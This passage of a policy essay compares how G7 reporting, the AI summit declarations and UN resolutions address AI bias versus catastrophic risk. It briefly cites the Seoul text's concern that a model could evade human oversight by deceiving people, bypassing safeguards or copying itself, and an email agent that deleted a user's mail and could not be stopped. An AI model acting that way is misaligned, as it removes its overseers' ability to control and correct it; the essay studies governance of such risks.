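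Meta and Mistral AI helped shape the questionnaire, as Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) note in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, but neither was among the 25. Chinese developers could not take part. Bogen and colleagues explain that participants must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD principles. This rule also excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

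The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks* (September 2025). Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes different practices for the two kinds of harm. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model has a certain dangerous ability. This at least partly makes up for the code's lack of a pass mark, though each company chooses its own threshold. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks and had more advanced evaluations. A small number of organisations were looking into security concerns about artificial general intelligence.

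The summary covers bias mostly as research on detecting bias and evaluating fairness. The guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which draws on the same reports, has more practical detail. Many organisations combined numerical measures, such as bias scores, with expert judgement. They filtered training data, fine-tuned models and moderated outputs to reduce bias. The guide also suggests a dashboard that tracks results for each group, so the operator can pause and correct a system when the figures drift. Its advice on identifying and managing risks includes no comparable suggestion for weapons or self-replication.

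When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports are weak evidence for this because the OECD does not verify the substance of the answers. It checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages and found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some leading model developers pointed to their own published policies but were vague about how these worked in practice. Telecommunications and IT services firms had thorough general procedures but said little about frontier risks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed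 reports and fund Brookings, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

A reader can learn from a company's report that it tests for bias, but usually not whether women fare worse than men. The reader can also learn that the company has a threshold for dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily how close its models are to it. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking whether each report covers both frontier and "current/everyday harms". This would identify companies that report on only one kind, but a yes-or-no answer would reveal little about the quality of their work.

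Companies have resisted stronger comparisons. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, then presented a sample ranking at a meeting that most of the interviewees attended. Some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, companies argue that rankings could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. They have a point, since a company that publishes a poor fairness result looks worse than one that publishes nothing. But this problem arises because companies can choose what to disclose, and an honest company would have less to lose if every company had to publish the same few figures.

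### Smaller firms in 2025 and 2026

The next two G7 presidencies kept the code in use and turned towards smaller organisations. Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, produced a toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the toolkit identifies three of the 11 actions as especially hard for such firms: assessing risks throughout a system's life, dealing with incidents after deployment, and using technical standards. It reduces the first to thinking carefully about what could go wrong before adopting an AI system, which is reasonable advice for a firm buying a hiring tool but has little to do with self-replication.

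Under the French presidency, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has separate tracks for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy them. This should help with bias, since deployers often control the setting in which discrimination occurs. The OECD also updated the questionnaire for agentic AI, the kind of system that deleted Summer Yue's email. Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and combines multiple-choice answers with written ones. This should make reports easier to compare, but it won't help readers verify them.

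By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to report, more than twice as many as in the first round. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, many smaller firms and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Google, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list of pledges the OECD published the day after the launch, although Google and Anthropic had reported in the first round. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 go into the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* review, the successor to the 2025 analysis.

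## The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Two days after the G7 released its code, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, at the first of a series of AI summits. Governments issued further declarations in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley declaration covered both fairness harms and catastrophic risk. The Seoul declaration dropped bias, the Paris declaration dropped catastrophic risk, and the New Delhi declaration dropped human rights and the word "safety".

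The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes the series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact. The declarations did move away from catastrophic risk, but everyday harms such as discrimination did not take its place, though the description could suggest they did. Bias disappeared from the declarations before catastrophic risk did, and "impact" in New Delhi mostly meant benefits.

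### Bletchley: two harms and one agenda

The UK called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and published five objectives two months beforehand. Four were about frontier AI or safety research, and the fifth was about using AI for good, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). None mentioned discrimination, but the declaration included wording on fairness, either because other delegations asked for it or because the UK expected them to.

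*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs and treats fairness harms very differently from catastrophic risk.

| Paragraph | Fairness harms | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI's promise | Protecting human rights | "Safe" AI in general |
| 2. AI in daily life | Housing, employment and justice, as places where AI is in use | Nothing |
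| 3. Risks in daily life | Human rights, fairness and bias mitigation, all "critically important" | Safety and human oversight in general |
| 4. Frontier AI | Nothing | Misuse, "issues of control" and "catastrophic" harm |
| 5. Cooperation | A "broad range of risks", through existing bodies | A promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation |
| 6. Who should take part | Inclusive AI and the digital divide | Nothing |
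| 7. Developers' responsibilities | Nothing specific | Safety testing, to prevent misuse and "issues of control" |
| 8. Agenda for action | Nothing | Shared science, national policies and tools for safety testing |
| 9. Research | Nothing | A network for research on frontier AI safety |
| 10. Future talks | An "inclusive global dialogue" | More research on frontier AI safety |

The third and fourth paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration use about equally strong language. In the third, the signatories affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing" fairness, bias and the other issues it lists. In the fourth, they call a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". A reader who stopped there could reasonably conclude that governments had given both kinds of harm the same weight.

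The verbs used for bias and frontier AI differ more. On bias, the signatories "welcome" efforts in other forums and the recognition that it "needs to be addressed", but they do not assign the work to anyone. On frontier AI, they "resolve" to cooperate more closely and to support a research network. The eighth paragraph sets out an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk", and no other risk has one. After Bletchley, a government with a leading AI laboratory had agreed to develop policies and testing tools "as appropriate", but a government running a discriminatory benefits model had nothing new to do.

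A division of labour could justify this. Other bodies were already working on fairness, and the UK and other nations welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty about AI and human rights at the summit. Much less was under way on loss of control, which the G7 had covered two days earlier in one short entry on self-replicating models. But the forums had different members. China and India agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but neither belongs to the Council of Europe or was on the OECD's list of adherents. UNESCO's recommendation covers both countries, but it is soft law too.

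Participants at the summit disagreed about priorities. According to the UK government's summary, they found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but some also saw wider societal harms as an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. They discussed biased training data and the danger of AI "amplifying biases and discrimination". Participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy" as frontier risks. These remarks are much more specific about discrimination than the declaration, which does not contain the word. But the summary is the UK's own account of the discussions, and no other government had to agree to it.

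The summit's practical results mostly concerned frontier AI. Some governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. All the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK also announced a national AI Safety Institute, with a remit running from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. It was the only new institution at Bletchley explicitly assigned both fairness harms and catastrophic risk.

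### "Inclusivity" and severe risk in Seoul

South Korea and the UK chaired the next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science, a longer ministerial statement, and a set of company commitments. Each document is more specific about catastrophic risk than the one listed before it, and none mentions bias.

Only ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). China and India were not among them. The declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Inclusivity is the goal closest to concerns about discrimination, and the declaration includes some related ideas, such as bridging digital divides, promoting "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and bringing more people into discussions about AI. It also makes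 a general call to protect human rights, but it does not mention unequal treatment by AI systems.

The leaders were almost as vague about catastrophic risk. They supported the creation of AI safety institutes and took note of the company commitments, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. The annex states an ambition to build an international network for AI safety science and lists possible steps, such as sharing evaluations and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

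Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the longer statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but were not among the 27, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement, which has separate headings for safety, innovation and inclusivity.

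The severe risks all come under "Safety". One is that a model could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Another is that a model could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. This describes loss of control much better than Bletchley's "issues of control". It also improves on the G7 code's entry about models that copy themselves or train other models, because the condition about permission distinguishes a runaway system from a developer's routine work.

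The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as a main result of the meeting.

"Inclusivity", by contrast, covers sharing AI's benefits equitably among people, "including vulnerable groups", along with education, digital literacy, linguistic diversity and a greater role for developing countries. These are fairness concerns of a kind, since people can suffer from being shut out of a useful technology. But they differ from the harm that can occur when an agency uses AI on someone, such as when a welfare benefits model wrongly flags a woman for investigation.

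The ministers mentioned welfare only as an area that AI could improve. Under "Innovation" they praised "automated procedures" that make public services easier to use, and under "Inclusivity" they recognised AI's potential for "strengthening social safety nets". The closest they came to addressing discriminatory systems was a general sentence encouraging organisations to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". A civil rights lawyer could cite that sentence, but it sets no threshold or deadline.

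Sixteen companies accepted the third text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although China had not joined the ministerial statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

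That amounts to a conditional red line, which each company sets for itself with some input from its government. It fills a gap in the Hiroshima code by making developers decide in advance what would stop a release. The text doesn't mention bias or inclusivity, and the closest it comes is a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks".

Thresholds could work for bias too. A developer could decide, for example, not to release a hiring model that shortlists qualified women at less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. Outsiders could check this more easily than a threshold for weapons, since they would need only a set of test applications. Such a threshold would suit a company selling a hiring tool better than one selling a general-purpose model with many other uses.

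The company commitments had more follow-up than any of the government texts, but the follow-up was poor. The number of companies later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after Seoul. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them.

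### Paris: inclusion and sustainability

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis describes the new name as a move from safety towards AI adoption.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, focuses mainly on inclusion and sustainability. The first of its six priorities is to make AI more accessible and so reduce digital divides, and another is to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". The signatories stressed the urgency of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

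The statement's signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and included human rights and gender equality among the subjects for a "global reflection" on AI governance. But as in Seoul, they did not mention bias, discrimination or fairness.

In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", the only specific AI risk in the paragraph. The statement does not mention frontier AI, weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. It also has no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had hoped to have proposals for these ready by then.

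The new institutions reflect the same priorities. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models and computing power. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. The jobs observatories might find discrimination in hiring, but the signatories did not ask them in the statement to look for it.

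Bias did appear elsewhere in Paris. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes three policy statements at the summit, including one on work that encouraged safeguards against bias in hiring and management systems. Another called for limits on fully autonomous military systems. Because these statements were separate from the main text, a government could endorse the main text without taking a position on biased hiring tools.

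### Why the US and the UK refused to sign

The first-day list of Paris signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 signatories. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but were missing from the Paris list. Their absence attracted far less attention, and it is unclear whether they refused to sign.

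The UK gave its reasons publicly in a letter from the minister Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". The UK signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it probably did not object to the environmental theme.

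The statement does not mention national security, which is consistent with that part of the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, still found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with US partners.

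The United States "declined to set out its reasons", the Law Gazette reported, so any account of them is second-hand. According to CSIS, US officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". His remark is consistent with that account but does not show which sentences, if any, the US wanted to remove.

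If these accounts are right, the two governments wanted partly incompatible changes. Clearer global governance would have pleased the UK and annoyed the United States. But a shorter text with less about inclusivity and more about security might have suited both. The declaration they endorsed in New Delhi a year later was much closer to such a text.

People worried about catastrophic risk objected to the Paris text for reasons closer to the UK's. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found it vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Loss of control came up mainly at side events. CSIS also reports that many companies had complied with their Seoul commitments, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security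 Institute.

### New Delhi: neither harm

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. About 300,000 people attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants, describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not mention bias, discrimination, fairness or human rights, nor does it mention loss of control or catastrophe. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Fortune (2026) describes the declaration as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development", which fairly summarizes its spirit, though neither adjective appears in the text.

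One sentence in the New Delhi declaration looks like a remnant of the older texts. At Bletchley, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters were reusing agreed language, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and removed the urgency. "Security aspects" could refer to AI-designed pathogens, stolen model weights or ordinary hacking.

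The declaration's closest reference to fairness is a hope that AI will "uplift all sections of society" by giving people access to knowledge, services and opportunities. As in Seoul, the text covers the harm of having too little access to AI, but apparently not the harm an AI system can do to people.

Each theme of the declaration comes with at least one initiative, which governments either "take note of" or "recognise".

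| Theme | Initiative |
| --- | --- |
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices |
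| Skills | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Energy and infrastructure | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Taking note of something is also among the weakest things a government can do in a diplomatic text, since it does not imply approval. The Trusted AI Commons is the initiative most relevant to both kinds of harm, because its tools could include tests for bias and for dangerous capabilities. But the declaration does not require it to include either kind of test, or require anyone to use them.

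A separate commitment at the summit went a little further on fairness. Organisations and governments will work together on datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This addresses a real inequality, because a health chatbot that works badly in Tamil gives Tamil speakers worse advice. Such testing would not have revealed that the Swedish benefits model flagged too many women. The commitment also differs greatly from the one in Seoul, where companies promised to withhold any model they could not make safe enough.

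### 86, 88 or 91 endorsers

News reports give different totals because countries kept joining. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations, a total of 88, had endorsed the declaration when it came out on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February. The final figure is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. The embassy's list has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organisations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

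On Friday 20 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the declaration had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped the total would pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government then delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures.

The delay did not weaken the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a draft that the Council circulated to EU members on 10 February. It matches the final version almost word for word, except that the number of countries is left blank. The late endorsers therefore joined a text that already contained neither harm. Negotiators may have removed stronger language before then, since the draft is labeled "revised".

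The endorsing countries included China, Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Few texts win support from all seven, and it is hard to imagine them all endorsing one that contained a serious commitment on surveillance or weapons.

### "Generic voluntary promises"

Critics objected mainly to how little the declaration required. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, who called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the breadth of support, and the US endorsement in particular, as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports criticism of the lack of binding human rights safeguards. It also cites the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, which argued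 for safeguards against algorithmic discrimination from the design stage.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-chaired the OECD's futures group, was kinder. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He wanted countries to build on them with binding law. His optimism is harder to share because the declaration names no risk for a later law to address. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could add one.

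Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit on Friday that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and the next day the United States endorsed a global declaration on AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's text supports this reading. Its preamble includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty", and none of its initiatives obliges a government to do anything, so the endorsement did not contradict Kratsios's statement.

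Kak's inference is harder to judge. US support shows that the text contains nothing the administration considers a threat to its industry, but not that companies shaped the wording. India also had its own reasons for wanting a declaration about access and growth.

### Hosts, Washington and a larger membership

Few of the words for either harm lasted through all four summits.

| Wording | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
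| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bias" or "fairness" | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| "Discrimination" | No | No | No | No |
| "Human rights" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems that escape human control | "Issues of control" | "Evade human oversight" | No | No |
| Very serious harm | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | No | No |
| "Safe" or "safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The hosts' priorities explain much of this, since each host had the advantage of drafting the text and wanted something different. The UK wanted cooperation on frontier safety. France wanted investment in its AI sector and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS notes that President Emmanuel Macron presented the European model of AI as one that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, rather than emphasizing rights and safety as the EU usually does. India wanted affordable access to AI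 and expected over $200 billion in investment within two years. Brookings connects the focus on diffusion to a fear, shared well beyond India, of being left out of AI altogether.

The change of US administration in January 2025 probably mattered more in New Delhi than in Paris. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, long after France had chosen its themes. By 2026, any host wanting a US signature knew roughly what to avoid. The New Delhi text does not mention inclusivity, diversity, gender or climate change, and its signatories call for "energy efficient" AI where the Paris signatories wanted "sustainable" AI. It also leaves out the UN dialogue and scientific panel, which the Paris signatories had backed by name. These omissions closely match the reported US objections to the Paris text, but the evidence is circumstantial because there is no public record of who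 asked for what.

A larger membership also made agreement harder, as CSIS argues about Paris, where more than 100 countries took part. New Delhi had even more endorsers, so more governments might object to a phrase about surveillance or human rights. Yet 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and they had accepted much stronger wording at Bletchley.

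References to bias probably disappeared in Seoul because of how the organisers divided up the subject. "Safety" mostly meant severe risks from frontier models and "inclusivity" meant sharing the benefits, so a system that treats people unequally did not clearly belong under either heading. Neither Trump nor the number of countries can explain the change, because Joe Biden was still president and the leaders' declaration had only 11 parties, most of them Western democracies that had accepted "bias mitigation" six months earlier.

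## The UN General Assembly's "safe, secure and trustworthy" resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, Resolution 78/265, two months before the Seoul summit, whose declarations left out bias. The resolution covers discrimination in more detail than any of the summit declarations but has very little on catastrophic risk.

The resolution's key phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), an article from the American Society of International Law. The order required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government and included provisions on equity and civil rights. It therefore addressed both frontier models and discrimination, but the UN resolution left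 out most of the concern about frontier models.

### Adoption without a vote

The United States was the main sponsor. A US official told the Associated Press, in a report that Medicine Hat News carried, that the country negotiated for about three months and accepted input from 120 countries. On 11 March 2024 it tabled the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), with 54 co-sponsors. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, it had 123 sponsors, including the United States and China, based on the names in the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). Russia and Cuba did not sponsor it, but neither forced a vote.

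Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". Mexico, which was not a sponsor, had asked to explain its position, but the Assembly's president refused because the item was already closed. Before it closed, Thomas-Greenfield had told the Assembly that her government took the resolution's reference to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer.

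In the same speech, she said AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes in elections, algorithmic bias and disruption to jobs, none of which threatens human survival. Kamala Harris, then vice president, was more explicit in a statement that day, in which she wanted governments to address everything from "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to harms such as bias. The US government clearly cared about both, but its resolution mainly covers harms such as bias.

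Thomas-Greenfield also named the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima process among the initiatives behind the resolution. The resolution contains none of their wording on weapons or loss of control. The sponsors are unlikely to have found such wording unacceptable in principle, since all 28 countries at Bletchley except Rwanda sponsored the resolution.

The more likely reason is its subject, sustainable development, which appealed to countries that have no frontier AI and want access to the technology. A week before the adoption, the first sponsors urged others to co-sponsor the resolution. Their statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024), mentioned poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education, but no specific risk from AI.

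### A definition that leaves out control

Unlike the OECD principles, resolution 78/265 defines its umbrella term, "safe, secure and trustworthy". Such systems are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", fully respect, promote and protect human rights and international law, and are "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". The definition covers only systems "in the non-military domain", throughout a life cycle from "pre-design" to "decommissioning".

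"Reliable" is the closest of these qualities to what an engineer means by "safe". None of them requires that people be able to stop a system. The life cycle includes decommissioning, so the drafters evidently expected people to retire AI systems, but they set no condition on how.

The definition applies much more clearly to discrimination than to an AI agent that evades its operators. It would be hard to call Försäkringskassan's benefits model explainable when the agency refused to release data on it, or inclusive when it wrongly flagged people of foreign background much more often than others. The evasive agent would arguably fail to be "reliable" and "human-centric", but showing this would take more argument.

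### What the Assembly asked states to do

The strength of the resolution's language varies a good deal by subject.

| Subject | Verb | What the Assembly wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal access to AI | "Resolves" | Closing the gaps between and within countries |
| Help for developing countries | "Calls upon" | Funding, technical assistance and technology transfer on agreed terms |
| Systems that cannot comply with human rights law | "Calls upon" | An end to their use |
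| Bias and discrimination | "Encourages", "where appropriate" | Standards for training and testing, including checks for bias in datasets |
| Human oversight | "Encourages", "where appropriate" | Review of automated decisions, human alternatives or redress |
| Accidents and malicious actors | "Recognizing", in the preamble | Nothing specific |
| Loss of control | None | Nothing |

The third row comes closest to a red line. The Assembly called on states and others to stop using, or not to start using, two kinds of AI system: those that are "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law, and those that create "undue risks" for people's enjoyment of their rights.

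Nine rights groups, including Access Now and Privacy International, strongly commended this sentence in a joint statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. They wrote that such language had been "an uphill battle" and urged states to go further by banning technologies such as emotion recognition.

Their praise is deserved, because the OECD principles rule out no specific use and the G7 code's closest equivalent is in its preamble. But the first test is very hard to fail, because an agency can nearly always argue that it could operate a model lawfully after some changes, and that compliance is therefore not "impossible". The second test is more useful, but the Assembly did not define "undue" or name anyone to decide what qualifies. Försäkringskassan could again have pointed to its human investigators. Sweden was one of the resolution's first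 sponsors, 15 months before its data protection authority opened an inquiry into the model.

The wording on discrimination is more practical. The Assembly encouraged standards for training and testing AI that protect people from "all forms of discrimination, bias, misuse or other harm", and gave "analysing and mitigating bias encoded in datasets" as an example. It added that these efforts should not disproportionately affect other people's beneficial uses of AI. A company could cite that condition to oppose a costly fairness test, but the condition could also prevent a crude fix that makes a model worse for everyone.

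A few phrases could support work on catastrophic risk. The testing standards also cover "misuse or other harm", and the preamble mentions "accidents". The Assembly encouraged states to promote testing before deployment, reporting of AI incidents, and sharing of information about risks, including those of "advanced" AI systems. A government that wanted to test frontier models could cite all of this, but one that did not want to would not have to justify its decision.

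The passage on human oversight is about automated decisions, not loss of control, though it is easy to misread. Its examples are reviewing such decisions and offering a human decision-maker instead. These measures help a person whom a benefits model has wrongly flagged, but they would not have helped Summer Yue stop her email agent.

The call to stop using certain systems might cover loss of control indirectly, since a system that nobody can stop could threaten the right to life. But the call concerns only use, and a developer could lose control of a model during training or internal testing, before anyone outside the company has used it.

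### What developing countries gained

The resolution addresses developing countries' concerns in its first operative paragraph and with its strongest verbs. These countries also had a say in the wording, which was new for many of them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G7 process and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of Africa's 54 countries but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

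This looks like issue linkage. The United States wanted global backing for its principles, and developing countries wanted technology, training and money. The text had to cover both discrimination and testing, and aid, to offer each side much of what it wanted. As part of that package, governments as different as Denmark and Saudi Arabia supported a sentence against AI systems that violate human rights. It is impossible to know how many would have accepted that sentence by itself.

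They gained much less in practice. The United States regarded technology transfer as voluntary, and the Assembly set no funding amount. The nine rights groups complained that the plan for closing digital divides relied on "stronger partnerships" when funding commitments were urgently needed. They also objected that states had negotiated the text only in plenary, without the Assembly's usual committee process.

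China led a second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary. He described the American one as "more general" and said the Chinese one was about capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI.

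The Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), repeats most of the earlier definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" but omits "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". In its one clause on discrimination, the Assembly encourages states to take "proactive measures to counteract racism, discrimination and other forms of algorithmic bias". The text mentions "potential risks and challenges" but does not refer to accidents or malicious actors.

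China's resolution also covers discrimination against companies and the countries they come from, which has little to do with a biased benefits model. In it, the Assembly called on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly used almost the same phrase but only recognised a need for more collaboration towards that goal.

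Capacity-building was also the only subject on which either resolution gave the Secretary-General a task. The Assembly asked him to report on the challenges that developing countries face and make recommendations at its eightieth session, which began in September 2025, "within existing resources". This is still more follow-up than either resolution provides for bias, and far more than either provides for loss of control.

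### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Rights groups had hoped the Compact would include language from resolution 78/265. That April, Global Partners Digital (2024), one of the nine groups behind the joint statement, had recommended that the Compact's human rights section reflect the resolution, which it considered an important precedent.

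ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the four aims of the Compact's section on AI: to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding, to make countries' governance approaches compatible, to build capacity in developing countries, and to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". None of the four contains the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" or repeats the call to stop using certain systems, and none is devoted to discrimination.

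The phrase "robust human oversight" is stronger than anything on the subject in resolution 78/265, and no list of examples ties it to automated decisions. A delegation worried about runaway agents can therefore invoke it as easily as one worried about models used in benefits decisions. Critics of the Compact thought this sort of breadth had drawbacks. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, successive revisions became "increasingly vague" to secure consensus. The foundation also reports complaints that the Compact's objectives had too weak a basis in human rights law.

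On 26 August 2025, the Assembly carried out two of the Compact's decisions by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, again without a vote. The resolution set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Resolution 79/325, adopted in 2025, lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, human rights and human oversight as separate themes. The 2024 resolution included respect for human rights in its definition of the phrase and treated human oversight as one way to promote systems that met that definition. Under the 2025 list, a delegate can discuss safe, secure and trustworthy AI without mentioning human rights or human oversight, because each has its own item.

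The separation probably helps people who work on fairness harms. They no longer have to argue that discrimination is a safety problem, and a debate about frontier models under the first theme cannot easily take up the time set aside for human rights. But a government that dislikes the human rights theme can focus on the others and still claim to be promoting trustworthy AI.

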